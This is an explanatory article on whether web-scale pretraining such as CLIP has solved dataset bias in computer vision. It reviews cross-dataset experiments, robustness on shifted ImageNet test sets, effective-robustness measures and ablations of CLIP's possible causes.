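# Whether web-scale pretraining has solved dataset bias

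## What dataset bias is and how it was first measured

In computer vision, dataset bias is a systematic difference between a collection of images and the visual world, or between two collections. Computer vision programs, called models, learn from examples to recognise what pictures show, and a model trained on a skewed collection tends to do worse on pictures from elsewhere. For years researchers used collections of a few thousand to a few million images. Some of the best-known recent models learned from hundreds of millions of images gathered from the web, and they do much better on unfamiliar pictures. It is still an open question whether this growth has removed dataset bias or only made it harder for people to see.

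"Bias" also has a social meaning, which covers stereotypes in the data and an unbalanced mix of genders or races. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, separate the two meanings with the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which would be mostly free of social bias but would still represent the world very badly. The two can overlap, since a face dataset with few dark-skinned people is biased in both senses, but the experiments on dataset bias concern how well a dataset covers the world.

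Nobody can directly measure how well a dataset covers the visual world, as Torralba and Efros pointed out in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). That would require a record of the visual world, which would be another dataset with its own biases. The visual world also depends on who is looking, since a wandering person and a wandering bird see different things. Torralba and Efros settled for indirect checks of how well datasets cover the common objects that people see in typical surroundings.

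Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, compare building a dataset to survey sampling. A pollster can attach an error margin to a result because they pick respondents at random. Dataset builders can't do the same for photographs because nobody can list all the possible ones (a conservative lower bound for one modest image size is 10⁴⁰⁰). Instead, they choose some categories and fill each with whatever a search engine or a camera supplies. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that larger datasets will not help and that dataset bias is unsolvable, though they allow for special cases such as every X-ray that one hospital takes in a year. Their argument concerns whether a dataset can be guaranteed to be representative. A dataset without that guarantee may still be far better than the one before it, and experiments are needed to measure how large its errors are.

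### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros began with a game in which people matched images to the datasets they came from. The players saw three images from each of twelve well-known datasets, including Caltech-101 (101 kinds of object, found through Google and cleaned by hand), PASCAL VOC (the dataset of a yearly competition) and ImageNet. Most people in the researchers' laboratories got more than 75% right, though the images were the most recognisable ones.

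Torralba and Efros then trained a classifier to identify which collection an image came from. They drew 1,000 images at random from the training part of each collection and converted each image into a simple numerical description. They tried four kinds of description, from a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail to a tally of local edge patterns. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, a standard method at the time that separates classes with flat boundaries. They tested it on 300 images from each collection's test part and repeated the procedure 20 times. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing, and accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images.

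Much of the classifier's success reflects expected differences between the collections. Some favour city streets and others countryside, some show whole scenes and others single objects, and the classifier mostly confused collections of similar kinds. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars, cropped from the pictures in five of the collections. The classifier still named the source 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The most recognisable cars revealed some of the reasons: Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had racing cars, PASCAL had cars at odd angles, and LabelMe had cars that were often partly hidden by small objects.

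### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Torralba and Efros also tested whether a model picks up the peculiarities of its training images and fails without them. This is the practical worry, since a recognisable source does no harm by itself. They chose six collections with labelled cars and people (SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC), trained a model on each, and ran every model on all six. The models had to find the images that contain the object (classification) and locate the object with a box (detection).

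The score is average precision, which is 100 when a model ranks every true example above every false one. These are the averages over the six collections that Torralba and Efros report:

| Task | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on the other five | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car detection | 72.4 | 44.8 | 38% |
| Person detection | 71.1 | 45.6 | 36% |
| Car classification | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |
| Person classification | 43.7 | 23.4 | 47% |

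(The paper prints a fall of 48% for car detection, which does not fit its own averages; 38% does.)

The size of the drop varied widely between datasets. Caltech-101 was so uniform that a car detector trained on it scored 100 on its own test images and 22.2 on the other datasets, while a detector trained on PASCAL fell only from 62.1 to 59.4. With Caltech-101 excluded from both training and testing, car detectors averaged 66.9 on their own datasets and 47.3 on the others, a fall of 29%. In person classification, models trained on PASCAL or ImageNet even did better on other datasets than on their own. Both scored 20.7 on their own test images, but the PASCAL model scored 48.3 on Caltech-101 and 50.5 on MSRC, and the ImageNet model scored 76.7 and 61.0.

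A fairer comparison holds the test images fixed and changes the training set. In car detection, the detector trained on the same dataset as the test images scored highest on five of the six test sets. The exception was MSRC, where the detector trained on PASCAL beat the one trained on MSRC by half a point. On PASCAL's test images, the PASCAL detector scored 62.1 and the other five averaged 34.6. The gap is real, but its size depends heavily on which datasets are included in the average.

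Torralba and Efros suspected four causes:

- Selection bias: the builders, or the search engine they used, favour certain kinds of picture.
- Capture bias: photographers tend to shoot an object in the same way, usually in the middle of the frame. Mugs on Google Image Search nearly all had the handle on the right.
- Label bias: one team writes "grass" where another writes "lawn".
- Negative set bias: the pictures that stand for "everything else" are too few or too similar.

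They checked the last of these by pooling the negative examples from all six collections at test time. Car detection performance fell by 20% for SUN09, 18% for LabelMe and 16% for PASCAL, presumably because the detectors misclassified unfamiliar objects as cars. It did not fall for ImageNet, which has more varied negatives.

"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" also estimated how much training examples from one dataset are worth when a detector is tested on another. For detecting PASCAL cars, one LabelMe car was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL car. Accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples, so a modest improvement over training on the 1,250 PASCAL cars then available would have taken about 50,000 LabelMe cars. That number is discouraging, but it suggests that enough images might make up for a poor match. This was not true of every pair of datasets, since cars from the other collections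 were worth nothing as training data for the Caltech-101 test.

Torralba and Efros argued that if a dataset defines a car as the rear of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family saloon from the side. They granted some of the case for blaming the algorithms instead. People grow up in narrow surroundings and still learn to see, and the methods of 2011 were crude. But better features did not solve the problem at first. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) describes a similar test on cars and cows with features from an early neural network. These features gave high accuracy within each collection, but accuracy fell almost as much between collections as it did with the older hand-designed features.

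### Web-scale pretraining and CLIP

The main change after that was in the supply of images. Web-scale pretraining means training a general model on millions to billions of images from the web, before anyone has chosen a particular use for it. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, the OpenAI model at the centre of the argument.

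Earlier models mostly learned from images that people had labelled with one of a fixed list of categories. Labelling is slow and expensive, but pictures on the web often come with text. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs by looking for texts that contained any of 500,000 search terms, most of them from Wikipedia. They took at most 20,000 pairs per term so that common subjects would not dominate the dataset.

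CLIP consists of two neural networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list that can be compared directly with it. Its training is contrastive, which means that it makes the lists for true image-text pairs more similar and the lists for mismatched pairs less similar. Each training batch contains 32,768 true pairs. For each image, the model computes its similarity to every text in the batch (the cosine of the angle between the two lists), multiplies the similarities by a learned factor, and converts them into probabilities that add up to one. The training procedure then adjusts both networks to raise the probability of the text that belongs to the image, at the expense of the other 32,767. It also runs the same calculation from texts to images and averages the two errors.

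Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler model that ignored word order. Switching the simpler model to the contrastive task made it another four times more efficient.

The same model can then classify pictures. To sort them into dogs and cranes, for example, one writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", runs the sentences through the text network, and assigns each picture to the sentence it matches best. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from the test dataset. The sentences need careful wording, because the word "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet contains both. Using the photo template instead of the bare class name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage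 points, and averaging over 80 different templates added another 3.5.

The best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. For dataset bias, the fact that CLIP did not train on those labelled examples matters more than its score, because it had much less chance to learn patterns specific to the benchmark. Every zero-shot result is therefore in effect a cross-dataset test.

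### Six collections

OpenAI kept CLIP's training data private, so experiments on web datasets mostly use public ones, and six of these appear often. YFCC, from *YFCC100M* (Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues, 2015), contains freely licensed pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. CC, from *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), contains web images and their alt-text, the description a web page provides for people who cannot see the picture. *WIT* (Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues, 2021) uses Wikipedia; the figures for it below come from the survey *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). LAION here means the English part of the collection in *LAION-5B* (2022). Both LAION and the dataset in *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) draw on Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the public web. ImageNet, from 2009, is the oldest of the six.

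| Collection | Size | Source | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 99.2 million photos, 0.8 million videos | Flickr uploads, 2004–2014 | Almost none; drops items that users had marked "screenshot" or "other" |
| CC | 12.4 million image–text pairs | Web images with alt-text | JPEG files over 400 pixels, not too elongated; rules on wording; text must fit image |
| DataComp | 1.4 billion pairs | Common Crawl | Top 30% by CLIP score, and visually close to ImageNet |
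| WIT | 11.5 million images with 37.6 million texts | Wikipedia, 108 languages | Quality of the match between image and text |
| LAION | 2.3 billion pairs | Common Crawl | English text, CLIP similarity above 0.28 |
| ImageNet | 14 million images (1.2 million in the usual 1,000-class version) | Search engines | Crowd workers labelled the images |

(Radford and colleagues also call CLIP's private data "WIT", for WebImageText. It has nothing to do with the Wikipedia collection.)

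YFCC, the least filtered of these datasets, is a good sample of Flickr but not of the world, because people post pictures there that they want others to see. Thomee and colleagues compared it with 100 million random Flickr uploads from the same years and found that the frequencies of subjects, cameras, dates and countries differed by only 0.02% on average.

At the other end, LAION and DataComp use a CLIP model to filter image-text pairs, removing those with low similarity scores regardless of how a person would judge them. For DataComp, Gadre and colleagues also sorted the images into 100,000 visual groups and kept only the groups nearest to some ImageNet training image. A collection from 2009 therefore influenced the selection of more than a billion recent web images.

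### What "solved" could mean

Since nobody can show that a collection represents the visual world, a claim that web-scale pretraining has solved dataset bias has to rest on something weaker. It could mean any of three things:

1. Datasets can no longer be told apart. This is Name That Dataset, which Liu and He repeated in 2024 with web collections and a modern network.
2. A model trained on one dataset loses nothing on another. This is the cross-dataset test, and Liu and He ran a modern version of that as well.
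3. A model keeps its accuracy when the test images change, for instance from photographs to sketches. CLIP's reputation rests mostly on this.

Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the others. Suppose one collection compresses its images slightly more than another. A classifier could identify the source of every image from the compression alone, while a car detector trained on either collection worked equally well on both. Or suppose we split a collection of photographs in two at random. No classifier will beat chance at telling which half new images come from, and a model trained on one half will do equally well on the other, but it may still fail on drawings because neither half contains any.

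The first test proves that the datasets differ if the classifier succeeds, but a failure is inconclusive because the classifier may be too weak to find the difference. Two datasets can also contain indistinguishable images but label them differently, in which case a model trained on one will still score lower on the other.

Accuracy on changed images depends on which changes the tester picks. A model trained on thousands of sketches will probably do well on a sketch test, but that result is weak evidence of how it would perform on a kind of picture missing from its training data. CLIP's accuracy can therefore vary much less than that of older models across the usual tests, while a network can still recognise the source of a single web image.

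## CLIP's accuracy on changed versions of ImageNet

The best evidence that web-scale pretraining helped comes from test sets that keep ImageNet's categories but change the pictures. A model that can recognise a banana in ImageNet's photographs should also recognise one in a sketch, or at an odd angle on a bedroom floor. Models trained on ImageNet often can't, but CLIP did far better when it appeared in 2021.

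A synthetic shift comes from a program that adds noise, blur or simulated fog to existing images. A natural distribution shift comes from differences in how people made or collected the images, with no alteration afterwards. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models and found that good results on synthetic shifts were at best a weak guide to results on natural ones. Natural shifts matter more for dataset bias because collections of photographs also differ in how people made or collected them.

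### Five test sets

These experiments repeatedly use five datasets. The sizes of the last four come from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which still uses those datasets to test CLIP-like models.

- ImageNetV2 is a repeat of the original. Its builders followed the steps that had produced ImageNet's test set as closely as they could and collected new photographs, so the differences are small and unintended.
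- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions (paintings, embroidery, toys and so on) from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains 50,000 black-and-white drawings and covers all 1,000 classes.
- ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs of objects in unusual positions, from varied camera angles and against varied backgrounds. Of its 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes. Its builders downloaded labelled pictures from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites, and kept only those that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got wrong.

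A low score on such a set would mean little if the pictures were harder or badly labelled, so Taori and colleagues chose sets whose labels people had checked. They also cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. ObjectNet may have some faulty labels, but a large drop in accuracy remains after allowing for them.

### CLIP against a ResNet-101

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model, used zero-shot, with a ResNet-101, a deeper relative of the ResNet-50 that had trained on ImageNet in the usual way. Both models score 76.2% on ImageNet itself, so neither starts with an advantage there. These are the 2021 results, as the percentage of images each model classified correctly:

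| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, but ImageNet-R has 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, so there are fewer wrong answers to choose from. The higher score therefore doesn't show that CLIP classifies paintings more accurately than photographs. To measure how much accuracy a model loses, Radford and colleagues compared each changed set with ImageNet pictures from the same classes.

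CLIP's 74-point lead over the ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A is the least informative number in the table, because the dataset's builders kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. A ResNet-101 has much the same design and learned from the same images, so it makes many of the same mistakes, whereas nobody selected pictures that CLIP would get wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while models only somewhat more accurate did much better. ObjectNet is a fairer test because its builders did not filter it against a particular model, and CLIP's lead there is still 40 points.

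Unlike an ordinary ImageNet model, CLIP can be given new class names by a tester. Radford and colleagues also used two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB, whose classes are broader than ImageNet's. One is "person", which ImageNet lacks, so for an ImageNet model the tester has to count "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as persons. Giving CLIP each set's own class names raised its accuracy by 26.9 points on YouTube-BB and 8.3 on ImageNet-Vid. Among the five sets in the table, it made a difference only on ObjectNet, of 2.3 points, so the large differences in the table must have another source.

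A ResNet-101 makes about five times as many mistakes across the seven changed sets as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models reduce the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the changed sets by up to 75%.

### Effective robustness

The comparison above works because the two models are equally accurate on ImageNet, but most pairs of models are not. If a new model beats an old one by five points on ObjectNet, it may be less sensitive to odd angles and backgrounds, or it may be better at recognising objects in general, including on ImageNet.

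The second explanation is usually enough. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet against accuracy on a changed set for 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special attempt at robustness. With suitably scaled axes, the points fell close to a straight line. The r², which is 1 when ImageNet accuracy predicts the other score perfectly, was 1.00 (rounded) for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.996 for ImageNetV2 with 219 models and similar lines for satellite images and wildlife photographs.

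Miller and colleagues also tried to move models off the line. Using CIFAR-10, an older dataset of very small pictures, they varied model size, training length and the number of training images, which ranged from 1% to 80% of the dataset. These changes moved models along the line but never above it. Training on more images of the same kind improved accuracy on both test sets in the usual proportion. If that holds for web images too, the size of CLIP's training set can't by itself explain why CLIP lies so far above the line.

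Taori and colleagues call the distance above the line effective robustness. For a model f, it is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the model's accuracy on the original test set and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the changed one. The function β gives the accuracy on the changed set expected of an ordinary model with the same original accuracy. If models scoring 75% on ImageNet usually drop 12 points on ImageNetV2, then β(75%) is 63%. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet but drops only 6 points gets 69%, so its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points.

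It would be simpler to define β as a fixed drop of 12 points, but the usual drop shrinks as models approach 100%. Taori and colleagues therefore fit the line to the logit of each accuracy, which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, ln(x / (1 − x)). The baseline then has the form

logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b

and the baseline models determine w and b. If w happens to be 1, the change of test set multiplies the odds by a constant. A model with 75% has odds of 3 to 1, and one with 63% has odds of about 1.7 to 1, so the constant is 0.57. An ordinary model with 90% on ImageNet (9 to 1) would then have odds of about 5.1 to 1 on ImageNetV2, or 84%. A 6-point drop is impressive at 75% and ordinary at 90%.

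Before CLIP, hardly anything produced much effective robustness on datasets like these. Most of the exceptions that Taori and colleagues found were trained on much more data, and their gains were small, at 2.1 points for a model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 for models trained on a billion Instagram pictures. More data didn't always help, since a model trained on 300 million of Google's images scored −0.23. The ResNet-101 in the table is an ordinary ImageNet model, so the last column roughly estimates CLIP's effective robustness, except on ImageNet-A, where the filtering makes the trend nonlinear. By this estimate, CLIP's effective robustness was much larger than any earlier model's.

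The line has exceptions, though. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the hospitals used in training scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that models with higher original accuracy do worse on the changed set. Effective robustness has no clear meaning in such cases because there is no dependable β to subtract.

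### What happened when CLIP trained on ImageNet

OpenAI's announcement of CLIP compares training on a benchmark's own images to studying for an exam using only past papers. OpenAI suspected that this "cheating" explains why ordinary models do much worse on other images, and tested the idea by adapting CLIP to ImageNet's training images.

Radford and colleagues left CLIP's image network as it was and trained a linear classifier on its features, using ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field roughly three years. On ImageNetV2 it rose by 5.8 points. It fell on the other four sets:

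| Test set | Change after adapting to ImageNet, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 |

Accuracy on the two video sets hardly changed, and the average over all seven sets fell slightly. The gain carried over only to the set built the same way as ImageNet. Most of what the new classifier learned was therefore specific to ImageNet rather than true of images in general. This is a clear case of dataset bias, measured on a single set of features.

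Adapting CLIP to ImageNet reduced its effective robustness to about that of the best earlier ImageNet models. The adapted model still got about 84% right on ImageNet-R, more than twice the ResNet-101's score. Its effective robustness fell mainly because its ImageNet accuracy rose, which raised β, the accuracy predicted for the changed sets, while its actual accuracy on those sets did not rise. Someone who needs a model for drawings would lose a few points of accuracy by adapting CLIP to ImageNet, but would still do far better than with the ResNet.

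Training on less ImageNet data had the same effect to a lesser degree. With 16 labelled images per class, a linear classifier on CLIP's features matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but did worse on the changed versions. Radford and colleagues did not know whether the classifier was exploiting accidental patterns in ImageNet, or whether other models and retraining methods would give similar results. They also warned that a zero-shot model can still benefit from accidental patterns shared by its training data and the test set. Training without ImageNet's labels protects a model from ImageNet's peculiarities, but not from those of the web as a whole.

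These results don't show what caused CLIP's gain, because CLIP had new data, new labels and a new training method all at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) later attributed the gain to the training distribution.

### Whether ImageNet is the right baseline

Effective robustness treats accuracy on ImageNet as a neutral measure of how good a model is. But the ImageNet test favors models trained on ImageNet, and CLIP wasn't, so its score may understate its general ability. In that case β, the accuracy predicted from that score, is too low for CLIP, and its effective robustness comes out too high.

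Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) raised and tested this objection in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They trained some models on ImageNet and some CLIP-type models on 15 million image-text pairs from YFCC, the Flickr collection. They also built a YFCC test set by matching captions to ImageNet's class names. On ImageNetV2, the YFCC models mostly did better than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, but mostly did worse than ImageNet models with the same accuracy on the YFCC test set. The ImageNetV2 scores were the same in both comparisons, so which group looked more robust depended only on which test set was used as the baseline.

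Each group does unusually well on test images from its own source, which explains both results. Its accuracy on those images therefore overstates how well it will do elsewhere. Torralba and Efros found the same effect with car detectors in 2011, and it evidently persists with training sets of millions of web images.

Shi and colleagues proposed using both home test sets at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the web test set, the expected accuracy on the changed set becomes

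logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

The line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is the distance above it. To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues used models trained on each dataset and on mixtures of the two. They did this once for ImageNet and YFCC, and once for ImageNet and 15 million pairs from LAION. The table gives the average effective robustness over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. (They left out ImageNet-A because of the way its builders filtered it.)

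| Comparison | Models trained on | ImageNet as only baseline | Both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

With both baselines, the advantage of the web models nearly vanishes. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone predicted accuracy on ImageNet-R poorly (R² of 0.216, average error of 9.2 points), while the two accuracies together predicted it closely (R² of 0.982, average error of 1.3 points). Shi and colleagues found the same effect without web data. On CIFAR-like test sets, ImageNet models led CIFAR-10 models by about 4.0 points of effective robustness with CIFAR-10 as the only baseline and by 0.8 with both. They concluded that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers.

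The improved fit calls for caution, partly because adding a second predictor, here accuracy on LAION images, always improves a fit to the same data. A model that does much better on LAION images than its ImageNet score suggests has almost certainly trained on LAION, so the plane can account for a difference between the two groups whatever its cause. Shi and colleagues partly addressed this by testing models they had kept out of the fit. For publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. On ImageNet-R it fell from 39.8 to 7.5, which leaves some of the advantage unexplained.

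The more serious problem is that the web test set may partly measure the same skill that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are meant to test. The method assumes that ImageNet and the web collection resemble each other much more than either resembles the changed sets. But if a web collection contains many drawings, its test set may contain them too, and controlling for accuracy on that test set would then remove a real advantage along with the false one. Shi and colleagues accept that the changed sets may be more familiar to web-trained models than to models trained on ImageNet. Researchers also cannot apply the method to OpenAI's own CLIP, because it requires a test set drawn from the training data, which OpenAI kept private.

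The objection does not affect the raw scores on ImageNet-R, which were 88.9% for CLIP and 37.7% for the ResNet-101. It does undermine the stronger claim that web-trained models lose unusually little accuracy on images unlike their training data. The evidence from Shi and colleagues suggests that a web-trained model's accuracy on changed images is roughly what its accuracy on ImageNet and on web images together would predict. Web-scale pretraining widened the range of images familiar to models, which is useful but a weaker achievement than making their accuracy independent of where the images come from.

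### Scores since 2021

Newer models score much higher than CLIP originally did. *SigLIP 2* (2025) introduced a family of multilingual models from Google and reported significant improvements in zero-shot classification. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduced a model from Meta that did better still. Its largest version was trained contrastively, like CLIP, on 5.4 billion public image-text pairs, then briefly on 22 million videos with machine-written captions.

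Perception Encoder averages 86.6% over six tests, namely ImageNet and the five changed sets. On the same six, the scores in the 2021 table average 74.1% for CLIP and 39.8% for the ResNet-101. Results for a development version, after the video stage, give a closer view of three of the sets:

| Test set | CLIP (2021) | Perception Encoder, development version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 83.7 |
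| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 79.0 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 87.5 |

The drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 has shrunk from 6.1 points to 4.7, but a more accurate model should drop less anyway. If the odds rule from the earlier example holds, an ordinary ImageNet model with 83.7% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 74% on ImageNetV2. The newer model scores about 5 points above its expected accuracy, compared with nearly 6 for CLIP. This rough estimate suggests that the later progress on ImageNetV2 comes from better recognition in general rather than a further gain in effective robustness. The 15-point rise on ObjectNet is harder to explain this way, since ImageNet accuracy rose by half as much.

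Some of the improvement came from the training method. In *Perception Encoder*'s experiments, a final stage of training with larger images raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and the six-test average by 1.4. Random cropping, flipping and brightness changes added 0.7 points to the average and 2.4 on ObjectNet, even with billions of training images. The six-test average, which *Perception Encoder* calls "robustness", is plain accuracy and includes ImageNet itself, so it can rise without any gain in effective robustness. The video stage added 0.4 points on ImageNet and 1.7 on ObjectNet, perhaps because videos show objects from more of the odd angles that ObjectNet's photographers chose.

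## Separating the possible causes of CLIP's robustness

To find out which of CLIP's novelties made it robust, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues examined them one at a time in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They considered five possible causes:

- the size of the training set
- the training distribution, meaning the mix of images as distinct from how many there are
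- language during training, since CLIP learned from captions instead of class labels
- language at test time, in the form of prompts such as "A photo of a dog"
- the contrastive loss, the measure of error that CLIP's training reduces

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" leaves out the network's design and size because Radford and colleagues had already found that neither affected CLIP's robustness. It measures effective robustness, with ImageNet accuracy as the baseline.

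### Training set size

Fang and colleagues ruled out dataset size as a cause based on earlier work, without training a model on 400 million images themselves. Taori and colleagues had found, as Miller and colleagues did with CIFAR-10, that training on a random subset of a dataset changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

Training set size may still affect robustness indirectly. The lines for models trained on two different datasets need not be parallel, and in the comparison by Shi and colleagues the gap between the YFCC and ImageNet lines disappears at very low accuracies. More data moves a model up its own line, to where the gap can be wider. This may partly explain why models trained on up to 15 million LAION pairs averaged 9.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, while publicly released LAION models, with far more training data and a different network design,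 reached 39.8. The experiments with random subsets show that more data doesn't put a model on a better line, but CLIP might still have been closer to the ImageNet line with a small training set.

### Captions and class labels on the same images

Testing the effect of language requires one set of images with both captions and class labels. No suitable set existed, so Fang and colleagues made one from ImageNet, many of whose pictures came from Flickr. A 2011 release of ImageNet listed each image's web address, and they used the Flickr addresses to look up the original titles, descriptions and tags. They then removed offensive text and any picture outside the usual ImageNet training set. The result, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, a little over a third of that training set. The text names the image's class for 94% of them.

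They then trained a CLIP-type model on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the images and class labels. They also trained classifiers on parts of the dataset, which makes it possible to compare models of similar ImageNet accuracy. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Share of images used | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
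|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| CLIP-type | 100% | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier | 40% | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Classifier | 100% | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

The CLIP-type model fell between the two smaller classifiers in both ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the four changed test sets (11.7%, against 10.9% and 13.3%). It did somewhat better than both on ObjectNet and worse than both on sketches. Captions gave it no general advantage on changed images. It also needed all the training images to match the accuracy the classifier reached with about a third of them.

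Half a million captions may be too few for a model to learn much from language. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment using the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million captions, and trained only the image network. Accuracy rose to 38.3% on ImageNet and to an average of 15.6% on the four changed sets. That average is almost exactly what would be expected from the classifiers' results at that ImageNet accuracy.

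The extra words in the captions lowered accuracy. When Fang and colleagues replaced each caption with "A photo of a" and the class name, the CLIP-type model reached 50.5% on ImageNet, slightly more than the classifier's 48.7%. Trained on all of ImageNet with these captions, it reached 76.6% and was no more robust than an ordinary classifier. CLIP's method therefore works about as well as ordinary training when the text contains the same information as the labels, but it doesn't make a model robust if the training images come from ImageNet.

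### Web images without a language model

In the next experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the web images but removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, the 14.8 million YFCC images with English titles or descriptions, and started from a network trained on these images with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no text. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping it differently, and trains the network to produce similar features for copies of the same picture and dissimilar features for copies of different pictures.

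The network still had to learn the class names. Fang and colleagues searched every title and description for ImageNet's class names and their synonyms, and kept an image only if its text matched exactly one class. A photograph whose text matched only "church" was labeled a church, even if it showed something else. This left 1.7 million images, or 11.4% of the collection, spread very unevenly across the classes. One class had 280,351 images, another had one, and 47 had none.

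They trained the network on these labels for a single pass, sampling the classes equally often. Here is how it compared with a CLIP model that had trained on all the images and captions:

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on changed sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then labels from text matching | 35.7 | 18.8 |

Both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the changed sets, and their effective robustness was similar. A model can therefore match CLIP's robustness on these images without a text network and with labels for only a ninth of them. Those labels still came from text, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can do without text altogether. Fang and colleagues concluded that the varied web images make the model robust, and that language helps indirectly because captions let researchers train on such images without paying anyone to label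 them consistently.

Comparing the two experiments shows the effect of the training images. The model with OpenAI's text network had almost the same ImageNet accuracy as the YFCC CLIP model, but it was trained on ImageNet's images and averaged 15.6% on the changed sets, while the YFCC model averaged 19.9%. The gap of about 4 points grows to about 7 if the YFCC average includes ImageNet-A. The two models also had different network designs, but Radford and colleagues' results suggest that this matters little.

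### Prompts and the contrastive loss

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of prompts by running over a hundred experiments with different wording on a trained CLIP model. They used OpenAI's templates, bare class names, or class names among random words. They also varied the source of the class names, the number of templates (from 1 to 80) and the number of synonyms. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate on ImageNet. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

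This happens because a model can gain effective robustness by getting worse. Suppose an ordinary model scores 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2, which puts it on the line, with zero effective robustness. If random guesses replace half its answers, its scores fall to about 37.5% and 31.5%. By the odds rule described earlier, an ordinary model with 37.5% on ImageNet should score only about 25.5% on ImageNetV2. The spoiled model now has about 6 points of effective robustness, though it is less accurate on both test sets. A small gain in effective robustness therefore means little when a model's accuracy is low for some unrelated reason, such as badly worded prompts.

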